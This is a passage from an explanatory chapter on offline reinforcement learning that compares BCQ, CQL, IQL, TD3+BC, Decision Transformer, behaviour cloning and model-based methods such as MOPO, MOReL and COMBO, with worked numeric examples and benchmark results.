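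Both conditions are necessary for this guarantee. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 10 with a probability of 5% and −1 otherwise, for an average of −0.45. Operators tried the risky action once in a hundred decisions and happened to get 10, as with the lucky action in the discussion of pessimism. Because the action is in the log, the constraint permits it, and BCQL values it at 10 and chooses it every time. The new policy averages −0.45, compared with about 0.99 for the operators' policy. BCQL does converge to the best policy in random environments if every action is sampled infinitely often, but then the constraint excludes nothing and ordinary Q-learning would converge as well.

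Failures of coherence are harder to notice. If a recorder drops every second row, or a log stops at midnight in the middle of a run, some next states have no recorded action, so the maximum over recorded actions is undefined. A developer who has thinned a log to save space should check for this.

### BCQ step by step

With continuous measurements, exact states almost never recur, so BCQL would permit only the single action recorded in each state. Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), the version for neural networks, instead permits actions that resemble what the log contains in similar states. For each sampled record, an update works as follows:

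1. A generative model proposes n actions for the next state, with n = 10 in the paper. The model is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to encode logged actions as random numbers and to reconstruct the actions from them. New random numbers then give new but plausible actions. BCQ keeps these numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, so that the proposals stay close to typical ones.
2. A perturbation network shifts each proposal slightly towards a higher Q-value, by at most Φ in each dimension of the action.
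3. Two Q-networks evaluate each shifted action. Its score is 0.75 times the lower estimate plus 0.25 times the higher one.
4. The reward plus γ times the best score becomes the training target for both Q-networks.

BCQ trains the generative model and the perturbation network alongside the Q-networks. To act, it generates ten actions, shifts them with the perturbation network, and takes the one with the highest value under the first Q-network.

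The weighted minimum in step 3 penalises disagreement between the two networks, which tends to be larger where data is scarce. If the networks' estimates for one action are 3.0 and 3.2, its score is 3.05. If their estimates for another are 1 and 7, its score is 2.5. BCQ therefore ranks the first action higher, although a plain average would rank the second higher, by 4 to 3.1.

The settings n and Φ determine whether BCQ behaves more like imitation or Q-learning. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, it takes whatever action the generative model proposes, which amounts to behaviour cloning. With very many proposals and a Φ as wide as the whole action range, it searches all actions for the highest Q-value, as ordinary Q-learning does. Between these extremes, n determines how rare an action can be and still have a fair chance of selection. If operators take the best action 10% of the time, ten proposals have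 a 65% chance of including it, and fifty have a 99.5% chance.

Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020), in *EMaQ*, studied a simplified BCQ without the perturbation network. For problems with a table of values, they proved that the policy never gets worse as n, the number of sampled actions, grows. The policy equals the behaviour policy at n = 1 and approaches the best policy within the behaviour policy's support. In practice, the Q-values and the generative model both contain errors, and a larger n makes these errors more likely to affect the choice of action. A faulty proposal that the model makes once in a hundred draws appears in about 10% of cases with ten draws, but in 98% with 400. On some of their robot logs, returns fell as n rose from 5 to 400. In most of their tests on simulated robots, even n = 5 improved markedly on the behaviour policy.

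Widening Φ carries a similar risk. When Fujimoto and colleagues increased it on Hopper's expert log, returns fell and the value estimates became less stable. They also tried removing the generative model and training a policy to choose actions on which four or ten Q-networks agreed. The value estimates stabilised, but the policy still strayed from the expert's actions and performed worse than BCQ.

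### Results on the robot tasks

BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the behaviour policy on every log, and it used the same settings throughout. Fujimoto and colleagues also tested a fourth log of imperfect demonstrations, with 100,000 steps from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. Behaviour cloning and ordinary deep reinforcement learning both did poorly on this log, but BCQ clearly outperformed the noisy expert because it could use the rewards to separate good actions from bad ones.

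Unsurprisingly, behaviour cloning performed best on the pure expert log, because there was nothing to improve on and estimating values could only add errors. This fits the earlier result that copying is hard to beat when the best action makes up most of the records.

The evidence comes from simulated robots, with five runs per test. With slightly different settings, BCQ sometimes became unstable on another robot, HalfCheetah, after 750,000 or more training steps. The comparison by Ghasemipour and colleagues gave more mixed results. On a scale from 0 to 100, BCQ scored 69.3 and behaviour cloning 46.2 on one set of kitchen tasks, but BCQ scored 25.5 and behaviour cloning 59.0 when a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a small maze. Both scored zero in the largest mazes.

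### The discrete version and the Atari tests

Where there are only a few possible actions, the method is much simpler. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, train a classifier G(a|s) to predict the logged action, and allow an action only if

G(a|s) / max G(â|s) > τ

where the maximum is over all actions â. The Q-learning update and the final policy then use only the allowed actions. If the classifier gives three actions probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%, the ratios are 1, 0.42 and 0.25, and the threshold of 0.3 used in the paper excludes the third action. A threshold of 0 gives ordinary Q-learning and a threshold of 1 gives imitation.

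Fujimoto and colleagues tested discrete BCQ on nine Atari games. The log for each game held 10 million steps from one partly trained DQN, a deep Q-learning program. The DQN took random actions 20% of the time in 80% of episodes, and almost never in the rest. Discrete BCQ beat every other method in all nine games, while ordinary off-policy methods mostly did worse than the noisy policy that produced the log. But in most games BCQ only matched the same DQN without the noise. Fujimoto and colleagues describe this as closer to robust imitation than to true batch reinforcement learning.

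The threshold largely explains this result. In a game with six actions, a DQN that acts at random 20% of the time takes its highest-valued action in 83% of cases and each of the others in 3%. The ratio is 0.04, far below the threshold of 0.3. An accurate classifier would therefore leave BCQ only the DQN's highest-valued action. A lower threshold would allow more actions, but the data would contain few examples of each added action.

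In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about Atari. They trained ordinary methods offline without a constraint, and the best of them beat a fully trained DQN in 49 of 60 games. The choice of algorithm mattered, since a plain offline DQN did so in only 17. But their logs also held 50 million steps per game from a DQN's entire training run, during which its policy kept changing. The two studies are compatible if variety in the data can substitute for a constraint. Most hospitals and plants have logs closer to the single-policy kind, and few could accept the risk of running a beginner's policy to add variety.

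### What limits the method

BCQ restricts actions by how likely they are in a given state, regardless of how rare the state is. If the log contains a state only once, the one action recorded there has an estimated probability of 100% and passes any threshold, although its value rests on a single record. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) presents small decision problems in which this rule fails. Adding data at first made the results worse, because rare states began to appear in the log and the learner relied on value estimates based on few records, and only very large logs corrected this.

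Liu and colleagues saw something similar on a newer version of Hopper, with 100,000 steps of imperfect demonstrations like those in the original test. BCQ at first outperformed both behaviour cloning and DDPG, but its performance collapsed as training continued. BCQ's weighted minimum is meant to penalise unfamiliar states, but evidently the penalty was too weak here. The collapse did not occur when they added a filter that ignored future value from the rarest 2% of states. In their theory, they likewise count the future value of any poorly covered state-action pair as zero, the lowest possible value, and the resulting policy is guaranteed to be close to the best one that the log covers well.

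The researchers could see the peak before this collapse because they ran the policy in a simulator throughout training. A developer with only a log can't see it, and so can't tell when to stop. Diverging value estimates are a useful warning, since they coincided with drops in performance in the Atari tests. But stable estimates don't guarantee a good policy. The passive agents of Ostrovski and colleagues failed even when their values were not inflated.

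The generative model is another weak point. Ghasemipour and colleagues compared two types of model that earned almost identical returns when their proposed actions were followed directly. Their simplified method performed much worse with the variational autoencoder than with the other type. A developer who checks only how well the model imitates the operators could therefore miss the difference.

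Finally, the constraint rejects good unlogged actions along with bad ones. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) objects that methods that stay strictly within the data therefore lose any benefit from careful generalisation. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) tries to separate beneficial unlogged actions from harmful ones, and reports that the actions it classes as beneficial have higher Q-values. That is weak evidence by itself, because those Q-values come from a learned network, whose estimates are most prone to extrapolation error for unlogged actions.

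## Choosing a method for learning from fixed data

BCQ avoids extrapolation error by restricting which actions the learner may consider, which requires a good model of the operators' behaviour. Most later methods pursue the same aim in other ways. Some penalise the policy for moving away from the logged actions. Others lower the Q-values of actions that the log doesn't support, or avoid computing values for unlogged actions altogether. Decision Transformer predicts which action would lead to a return that the user specifies, without using Q-values. None of these methods is best on every log, and sometimes plain behaviour cloning beats them all.

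### Staying near the logged actions

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, proposed BEAR, which keeps the policy within the support of the behaviour policy (the actions it might plausibly take) but doesn't match its frequencies. Suppose operators choose the best valve setting 10% of the time. Matching their frequencies would hold the new policy near 10%, whereas support matching allows it to choose that setting every time. In practice, BEAR samples a few actions from the policy and a few from a fitted model of the operators, and keeps a statistical distance between the two samples below a threshold. Like BCQ, it depends on that fitted model, which is hard to fit accurately when several people with different habits produced the log.

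Fujimoto and Gu found a much simpler method that worked about as well. In *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), they took TD3, an established method for live learning, and added one term to the objective of its actor, the network that chooses actions. For each logged state s and action a, the actor π in their method, TD3+BC, maximises

λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

The squared term is behaviour cloning. The weight λ is a constant divided by the average size of the Q-values, so the balance between the terms doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. If the logged valve opening is 0.5 and λQ rises by 0.2 per unit of opening, the objective is highest at 0.5 + 0.2/2 = 0.6. Even if that slope is wrong, the policy is only 0.1 away from what the operator did. TD3+BC matched the best offline methods of its time with less than half the computation.

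The squared distance causes problems when operators take different actions in the same state. If half of the drivers pass an obstacle on the left (−1) and half on the right (+1), the action with the smallest average squared distance is 0, which steers straight into the obstacle. Only the Q-term can prevent this, using its value estimate for an action that no driver took.

*Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tarasov et al., 2023) presents ReBRAC, which keeps the basic design but adds several choices that later papers had introduced. These include deeper networks, larger batches and a second imitation penalty in the training target of the Q-networks. Together, they made a large difference to the results.

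### Lowering the values of unsupported actions

A constraint on the policy doesn't correct the Q-function. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) trained BEAR on an expert log from the Hopper robot and compared the Q-values of logged actions with the highest Q-value among randomly chosen ones. The highest Q-value among the random actions was larger, the gap kept growing, and eventually the policy got worse. The paper's method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), places no constraint on the policy and trains the Q-function to give low values to actions with little support in the data.

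For a single state and a table of values, the simplest version of CQL minimises

α · Σ μ(a) Q(a) + ½ · Σ β(a) (Q(a) − y(a))²

Both sums run over the actions. Here y(a) is the ordinary Bellman target, β(a) is the share of records in that state with action a, μ is the distribution whose values training pushes down, and α sets how hard it pushes. The second sum contains β because training averages the error over the log. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each Q(a) is zero:

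α μ(a) + β(a) (Q(a) − y(a)) = 0

Solving for Q(a) gives

Q(a) = y(a) − α · μ(a)/β(a)

Suppose there are two actions with logged frequencies of 99% and 1%, μ is uniform, and α is 0.5. The common action's penalty is 0.5 × 0.5/0.99, or about 0.25, and the rare action's is 0.5 × 0.5/0.01 = 25. The learner will choose the rare action only if its target is almost 25 higher than the common action's. Penalties also accumulate through the Bellman equation. If every state has these frequencies and γ is 0.9, they lower the value of a policy that always takes the common action by about 0.25/(1 − 0.9) = 2.5.

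The standard version also raises the values of actions in proportion to their logged frequency, which changes the penalty to α(μ/β − 1). In the example, the common action now gains about 0.25 and the rare one loses 24.5. Individual Q-values can then be too high, but Kumar and colleagues prove that if μ equals the policy under evaluation and α is large enough, the policy's estimated value in each logged state is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. They also bound how far the final policy can fall below the behaviour policy, and the bound tightens with more records per state. The main proofs are for tables of values and assume that every action has a nonzero frequency in every logged state, which is true of few real logs.

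In the version for neural networks, μ weights each action in proportion to the exponential of its current Q-value, so two actions with Q-values of 1 and 5 get weights of about 2% and 98%. The penalty therefore mainly lowers the Q-value of the action that currently looks best, where an overestimate would do the most harm.

### What too much pessimism costs

CQL's penalty depends on how often operators chose an action relative to the alternatives, not on how many records there are. The rare action in the example has one record in a log with 100 records of the state, and 100,000 in a log with 10 million. In the larger log, the action's average reward is known almost exactly, yet the penalty is 25 in both. The penalty in the earlier one-step method, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the count, would be about 316 times smaller in the larger log. Kumar and colleagues note that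 the α needed for their guarantee falls as the data grows, so a developer should reduce it, but there is no simple way to find the right value from the log.

If α is too high, the learner rejects rare actions that are better, and the policy nearly copies the operators. This is safer than setting α too low, but it loses the improvement that rewards are meant to provide. The estimated returns will also be too low, so a developer may discard a policy that would have been an improvement.

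Results on Atari games suggest that pessimism helps most when data is scarce. With 1% of the records from a DQN's training run, the pessimistic method CQL scored 14,012 in Q*bert, compared with 384 for the better of two ordinary methods. With 10% of the records, the scores were 13,856 and 8,624, and an ordinary method scored higher than CQL in two of the other four games.

Over-pessimism is still a research problem. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) replaces CQL's one-step target with one that uses rewards from several consecutive logged steps. This draws the estimates towards the behaviour policy's values. Kim and Oh report that the change reduces the excess pessimism and clearly outperforms one-step methods on standard tests.

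### Learning only from actions in the log

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov et al., 2021) introduces implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids the problem of unlogged actions by never evaluating them. IQL trains a second network, V(s), to estimate how good a state is if the policy picks one of the better logged actions there. The Q-network's target is then r + γV(s′), which doesn't require choosing an action in the next state.

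V is an expectile of the logged actions' Q-values, a kind of lopsided average. With u = Q(s, a) − V(s), the loss for each record is

|τ − 1(u < 0)| · u²

where 1(u < 0) is 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. Squared errors therefore have weight τ when the logged action is better than V and 1 − τ when it is worse. (This τ has nothing to do with BCQ's threshold.) At τ = 0.5, V is the ordinary average, and as τ approaches 1, it approaches the value of the best logged action.

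Suppose a state has a good action worth 10 and a bad one worth 0:

| Share of records with the good action | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.9 | τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 9.2 |

*From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026), which still uses IQL as a component, gives the usual setting of τ as about 0.7. In the table, this value is adequate when good actions are common but gives little credit to rare ones. A higher τ does better in this simple example, but when estimates are noisy it also favours logged actions whose values are overestimated by chance.

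After training the values, IQL trains a policy to imitate the logged actions, weighting each one by exp(η(Q(s, a) − V(s))), where η is a setting. In the state with equal numbers of good and bad records, the policy copies the operators when η = 0. At η = 0.1, a good record counts 2.7 times as much as a bad one, so the policy takes the good action 73% of the time. At η = 0.5, this rises to 99%.

IQL can combine good steps from different episodes because it still passes values back from each state to the one before. But if an action was logged only once and happened to turn out well, its Q-value stays inflated, as in tabular BCQ. IQL is also sensitive to implementation details and settings. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that leaving out reward normalisation lowered IQL's total score by 17.2%, and setting τ too high lowered it by 16.2%.

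### Asking for a high return

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, treated offline reinforcement learning as sequence prediction instead of using Q-values and the Bellman equation. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict each logged action from the preceding states and actions and the return over the rest of the episode. To use the policy, the developer specifies a high return, and the network outputs actions likely to accompany it. They reported that the method matched or outperformed the leading offline methods of the time on Atari games and simulated robots.

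Training is as stable as supervised learning, and overestimated values can't spread from state to state. But the method has trouble when no single episode in the log was good throughout. In the boiler example where a wrong valve setting only wastes fuel, the best of ten start-ups probably got seven or eight of the ten stages right. Asking for a perfect start-up therefore means asking for a return that never occurs in the log, so the network has to extrapolate. A method that passes values back step by step can combine the good stages of different start-ups into a perfect one.

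Return conditioning also has difficulty when high returns depend on luck. In the earlier example, a safe action always gives 1, and a risky one gives 10 with a probability of 5% and −1 otherwise. Every record with a return of 10 contains the risky action, so a network conditioned on a return of 10 will choose it and average −0.45. More data doesn't help, because the network has correctly learned which action preceded a return of 10. Q-learning with enough records would average the outcomes and choose the safe action. Return conditioning therefore suits predictable systems whose logs contain some complete good episodes.

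### When behaviour cloning is enough

Behaviour cloning has few settings and no value estimates that could diverge. In the tests of BCQ, it did best on the pure expert log. On other logs, it often can't surpass the behaviour policy, as Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) note in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*.

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) show in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* that, in some environments, offline reinforcement learning can do better than cloning even when both methods have only expert data. They also show that a policy trained on sufficiently noisy, imperfect data can beat a clone of an expert, particularly on long tasks. In their experiments on robot manipulation, mazes and Atari games, offline reinforcement learning's advantage was significant when rewards were sparse or the data was noisy.

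Noisy data can help a policy learn to recover from mistakes. ALVINN's drivers were so careful that it had no recoveries to copy. A clumsier driver's data includes both drifting off course and returning, and the rewards distinguish the two. This works only if the noise is varied enough to include good actions and the rewards are reliable.

Cloning only the episodes with the highest returns is an intermediate option that takes little extra work. If this does as well as an offline method, the log probably contains whole episodes worth copying, and the offline method has added little. Filtering by return is unsafe when returns depend heavily on luck, for the same reason that Decision Transformer is.

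### What the benchmarks show

For several years, researchers compared these methods mainly on D4RL, a 2020 collection of logs from simulated tasks. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. Kumar and colleagues reported these averages for Hopper, over four runs of CQL and with the other figures taken from the benchmark's creators:

| Source of the Hopper log | Behaviour cloning | BEAR | CQL |
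|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 9.8 | 9.5 | 10.8 |
| Partly trained policy | 29.0 | 47.6 | 58.0 |
| Expert | 109.0 | 110.3 | 109.9 |
| Mixed records from several policies | 11.8 | 25.3 | 48.6 |
| Partly trained policy and expert | 111.9 | 4.0 | 111.0 |
| Random policy and expert | 10.1 | 10.1 | 110.5 |

No method did well with random data, and all did equally well with expert data. The choice of method mattered for data of intermediate quality, which is closest to what a hospital or plant would have. CQL's advantage was also large when the policy had to combine parts of different attempts. In two tests with a four-legged robot in a medium-sized maze, CQL scored 61.2 and 53.7, while behavior cloning scored 0 in both.

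CQL's results from human demonstrations were weaker than Kumar and colleagues' summary suggests. They describe CQL as the only method to outperform cloning on tasks with a robot hand. On the door-opening task, however, CQL scored 9.9 and cloning 0.5, on a scale where an expert scores 100. On one log from a pen-handling task, cloning scored higher than CQL, 56.9 to 40.3.

Later comparisons changed the ranking. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) rewrote the main methods in a consistent style and compared ten of them on nine D4RL datasets, with settings drawn from the ranges in the original papers. No method did well on every dataset. ReBRAC was best on five and IQL on four, at least for some number of trial episodes used for tuning on the target system. Earlier papers rarely reported how many of these episodes they used. Jackson and colleagues left CQL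 out of the single program that combines the other methods because they thought its performance didn't justify its complexity.

TD3-AWR replaces ReBRAC's imitation term with IQL's weighted version to keep the policy closer to good logged actions than to bad ones. It beat ReBRAC at every number of trial episodes on six of the nine datasets and lost to it on one. This looks promising, but the idea came from results on the same nine datasets, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

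Computing time is no longer much of a reason to prefer one method over another. With the new programs, a million training steps took 3.1 minutes for TD3+BC, 4.0 for IQL, 6.8 for ReBRAC and 9.8 for CQL on one graphics processor. A developer can therefore train several candidates, and probably should, because Bozkurt and colleagues found in July 2026 that changing only the random seed could significantly alter the outcome.

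### Long tasks, more data and larger networks

The D4RL logs usually hold about a million records. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether far more data would solve harder tasks. They used four of the hardest tasks in OGBench, a newer suite in which a simulated robot must reach whatever goal the user sets. The tasks included rearranging eight cubes, solving button puzzles, and walking a humanoid through a giant maze. They generated up to a billion records per task, which a real machine would need about 32 years to collect at one record per second.

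They removed as many other difficulties as they could. The policy received exact positions instead of camera images, the logs had good coverage, and the tests excluded goals that might be unlike the data. Still, none of the four standard methods, which included IQL, behaviour cloning and a close relative of TD3+BC, solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely with the eight cubes. Performance often levelled off well below full success, although the methods generally improved with more data on tasks with only two cubes or a smaller puzzle.

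Larger networks were not enough either. Park and colleagues made the networks in the method related to TD3+BC 35 times larger, reaching 591 million parameters and taking eight days to train. This helped on some tasks, but performance still levelled off and sometimes fell. Different architectures, longer training and larger batches also failed to fix the problem consistently.

They blame the number of steps over which the Bellman equation passes values back, since each update can add a small error. To isolate the effect, they built an artificial task like a combination lock, with up to 4,096 states in a row. One of two actions moves the learner forward and the other sends it back to the start. The data covered every state and action evenly, so missing records couldn't explain a failure. One-step Q-learning still did worse as the lock grew longer, and its Q-values were least accurate in the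 states furthest from the goal. The error that training minimises was about as low as for a version that worked much better, so it couldn't be used to detect the problem.

The better version used n-step returns. Its target adds up the rewards of the next n logged steps before using an estimate:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

With n = 64, a value crosses a lock of 4,096 states in 64 updates instead of 4,096. If every update added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the total error would be 0.64 instead of about 41.

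On the robot tasks, n-step returns substantially improved many of the results with the same network size. For the eight cubes, splitting the policy into a high level that chooses an intermediate goal and a low level that reaches it mattered more. SHARSA, a method that Park and colleagues built from both ideas, was the only one to make real progress on all four tasks, though it did not master all of them even with a billion records.

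This qualifies the earlier finding that long tasks favour offline reinforcement learning over cloning. A clone's mistakes compound as it acts, but errors in Q-values also build up during training, and either can ruin the policy on a long enough task. Using n-step targets shortens the chain of updates, but each target includes whatever the operators did during those n steps, so it is accurate only if they acted close to optimally over those steps. If the log contains mostly poor decisions, a large n limits the policy in the same way imitation does.

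### Which method to try first

Cloning is a useful baseline in every case below, because a method that can't beat it isn't worth its extra risk.

| The log | Try first | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| One competent, consistent operator, or no usable rewards | Behaviour cloning | Copies the operator's faults and can't recover from unfamiliar states |
| Some complete good episodes, in a predictable system | Cloning the best episodes, or Decision Transformer | Mistakes luck for skill |
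| Good steps scattered over many mediocre episodes | IQL | Misses rare good actions if τ is low and trusts lucky ones if it is high |
| Continuous actions with moderate variation around sensible settings | TD3+BC, then ReBRAC | Averages two different but valid actions |
| Few discrete actions and little data | Discrete BCQ or CQL | Too much pessimism leaves a copy of the operators |
| Hundreds of steps before any reward | n-step returns or a two-level policy | Inherits the operators' habits within each stretch |

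## Training inside a model learned from the logs

Cloning, Q-learning and Decision Transformer all train directly on the logged records. Model-based offline reinforcement learning first fits a model of the system to the log, then trains the policy partly on the model's predictions. The policy can therefore try actions that no operator took and get predicted results, but the predictions for these actions are the least reliable.

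### From records to synthetic experience

A dynamics model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and usually the reward. Fitting one is ordinary supervised learning. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) point out two advantages over Q-learning. The model learns from every record, even if nearly all rewards are zero, and its training targets are recorded outcomes, which don't shift during training as Q-learning's targets do.

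Many methods generate synthetic data with a procedure that Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, designed for live learning:

1. Pick a state from the log.
2. Let the current policy choose an action, and let the model predict the next state and reward.
3. Continue from the predicted state for k steps. The resulting sequence is a rollout.
4. Train the policy and its Q-function on the synthetic records, usually mixed with logged ones, and start again with the improved policy.

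Offline, no new records arrive to correct the model.

### Why training finds the model's mistakes

Suppose a boiler's operators always kept a valve between 40% and 60% open, and output rose steadily over that range. A model fitted to their logs may extend the trend to 100%, where the real boiler would trip its safety shutoff. The model's error on held-out records is tiny because those records also lie between 40% and 60%. But a policy trained in this model will open the valve fully, since the predicted reward is highest there.

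Random errors have a similar effect, because the search tends to pick a policy whose return the model overestimates, just as taking the maximum in Q-learning favors overestimated actions.

Researchers call this model exploitation. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained policies for four simulated robots in a learned model without any safeguard. The policies often did as well as those from the best methods that don't use a model, but on three of the robots the real return could drop quickly after a few hundred updates. As with BCQ's collapse, a developer with only the log might not notice the drop.

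### Compounding error and short rollouts

Each prediction becomes the input for the next, so errors build up. Suppose each predicted step stays valid with probability 0.99, and a rollout never recovers from an invalid step. The share of rollouts still valid after n steps is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 95% for five steps, 37% for 100 steps, and 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 steps. Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% raises the share for 100 steps to about 90%.

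Janner and colleagues therefore replaced a few long rollouts with many short ones that start from recorded states. Twenty rollouts of five steps produce as much synthetic data as one of 100 steps, and none of it is more than five predictions away from a recorded state. Their first theoretical bound didn't support this, since it was best at a rollout length of zero, which means not using the model. They justified short rollouts by measuring how the model's error grew as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. With more training data, the error grew more slowly than the bound assumed.

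*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview, describes two other ways to limit compounding errors. One method adjusts the length of each rollout based on the model's uncertainty, and the other predicts a whole stretch of states at once.

### Penalties and forced stops

MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization) subtracts a penalty from each predicted reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

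Here u estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ converts this error into lost return. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalised return in the model is no higher than its real return. The learned policy's real return is then lower than any other policy's by at most 2λ times the discounted sum of u along that other policy's path in the model. The factor of 2 has the same source as in the one-step problem.

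The penalty that the theory prescribes can be much larger than the error it guards against. Suppose a model of the heated house predicts a 1% chance that the room is cold after an hour of heating, when the true chance is zero. The predicted probabilities of "warm" and "cold" are each off by 0.01, so u is 0.02. With γ at 0.9 and rewards no larger than 4 in size, λ is 0.9 × 4/(1 − 0.9) = 36, and the penalty is 0.72 per hour. But a cold room is worth only 3 less than a warm one under "always heat", so the mistake changes the estimate by 0.9 × 0.01 × 3 = 0.027 per hour, about 1/27 of the penalty.

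In practice, Yu and colleagues choose λ by hand and replace u with a rough measure. They train an ensemble, which is a set of models fitted separately to the same log. Each model predicts a range for the next state and reward, and the measure is the widest spread that any model predicts. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it has no theoretical guarantee. It can also penalise an action with many records simply because the action's results vary.

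MOReL (model-based offline reinforcement learning) uses a cut-off instead. It trains four models and measures the largest disagreement between any two of their predictions. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, MOReL treats the state-action pair as unknown and moves the rollout to an artificial state called HALT. The rollout can't leave HALT and receives a large negative reward there at every step. In the heated house, with a reward of −4 per hour in HALT, entering it has a value of −40, compared with −10 for always heating in a warm room.

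The reward lost this way depends on when the best policy would first enter the unknown region. In Kidambi and colleagues' bound, the term for this loss is 2R/(1 − γ) times the expected value of γᵀ, where R is the largest possible reward and T is the step of first entry. For the heated house, this term is 80 if the best policy enters at once, 9.7 if it enters after 20 steps, and 0.4 if it enters after 50.

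Later methods still use forced stops. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the rollout when it enters an unknown region and sets all later rewards to 0. This is a penalty only if continuing would have earned a positive total reward. In the heated house, "always heat" receives a reward of −1 or lower every hour, so stopping would score better than continuing unless the developer first shifted the rewards upward.

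A soft penalty lets the policy take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar states, while a forced stop does not. Neither approach has been consistently better. On D4RL's Hopper log from a partly trained policy, MOReL scored 95.4 and MOPO 28.0, but on HalfCheetah's mixed records MOPO scored 53.1 and MOReL 40.2. MOPO did particularly badly on the Hopper log that combines data from a partly trained policy and an expert, scoring 23.7, compared with 56.0 for the same procedure without the penalty and 111.9 for behaviour cloning.

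### What ensembles miss

Both safeguards depend on the ensemble's uncertainty being high where the model is wrong. *COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) tested this on two tasks that required a robot to move differently from the way it moved in the log, and found that MOPO's measure of uncertainty predicted the model's true error poorly.

One likely reason is that the models learn from the same log and usually have the same design, so they may all extend the boiler's trend to 100% and make the same wrong prediction. If a broken meter recorded that heating at night uses no energy, they will all predict that too. Disagreement between the models can indicate missing data, but it isn't a test for faulty records or unrecorded causes.

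COMBO (conservative offline model-based policy optimization) needs no estimate of uncertainty. It applies the idea behind CQL to synthetic data, lowering the Q-values of state-action pairs from rollouts and raising those of logged pairs. With a table of values, each update gives

Q(s, a) = y(s, a) − β · (ρ(s, a) − d(s, a)) / m(s, a)

where y is the Bellman target, ρ is the pair's share of the synthetic data, d is its share of the log, m is its share of the mixture used for training, and β sets the strength. If half of the mixture is synthetic, a pair that is absent from the log has a penalty of 2β, however rare it is. CQL's penalty has no such ceiling: it grew to 25 for the rare action in the earlier example. A pair that is more common in the log than in the rollouts gains value.

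COMBO can also be tuned without live trials. Yu and colleagues chose the settings that gave synthetic pairs the lowest Q-values relative to logged pairs. Researchers tuned many earlier model-based methods by running policies on the target system, which defeats the purpose of offline learning.

### States at the end of a rollout

Short rollouts can end in states whose Q-values are never trained. Suppose the log contains boiler temperatures up to 100°, and the temperature can rise by at most 1° per step. A five-step rollout can reach 105° only on its last step. The Q-value at 104° depends on the Q-value at 105°, but no synthetic record starts at 105°, so training never corrects that value. If the network overestimates it, the error spreads to the Q-values at lower temperatures, and the policy starts steering towards 105°.

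Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) named these "edge-of-reach" states in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. To separate the effect of these states from that of model errors, they replaced the learned model with the simulator's exact dynamics and kept the short rollouts. With exact dynamics there is no model uncertainty, so penalties for it are zero. The scores below are for MOBILE, a leading method with such a penalty, and for RAVL, their remedy.

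| Log | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, exact dynamics | RAVL, exact dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, partly trained policy | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, partly trained policy | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, partly trained policy and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, partly trained policy | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |

Training in a perfect model made the policy far worse on Hopper and Walker2d. Sims and colleagues use the phrase "completely fail", which is too strong for HalfCheetah, where two of the three scores hardly changed. Still, their explanation is convincing. In a small artificial task, they corrected the Q-values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, and the failure disappeared.

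They conclude that uncertainty penalties had worked largely by accident. Uncertainty tends to be high far from the logged data, and edge-of-reach states tend to be there too, so the penalty kept the policy away from those states. The result should apply to MOPO and similar methods that rely on short rollouts. It is less clear whether it applies to MOReL, which, as Jackson and colleagues note, is meant to work without severely shortened rollouts.

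RAVL (reach-aware value learning) trains several Q-networks and uses the lowest of their estimates in each target. The networks disagree most at states that training never updates, so those states get low values. Sims and colleagues caution that models for the standard benchmarks are very accurate. On a system that is harder to predict, a developer may need both RAVL and a penalty for model error. Improving the dynamics model is a reason to check the policy again, because the old penalty may have been masking a fault in the Q-function.

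### New combinations but no new facts

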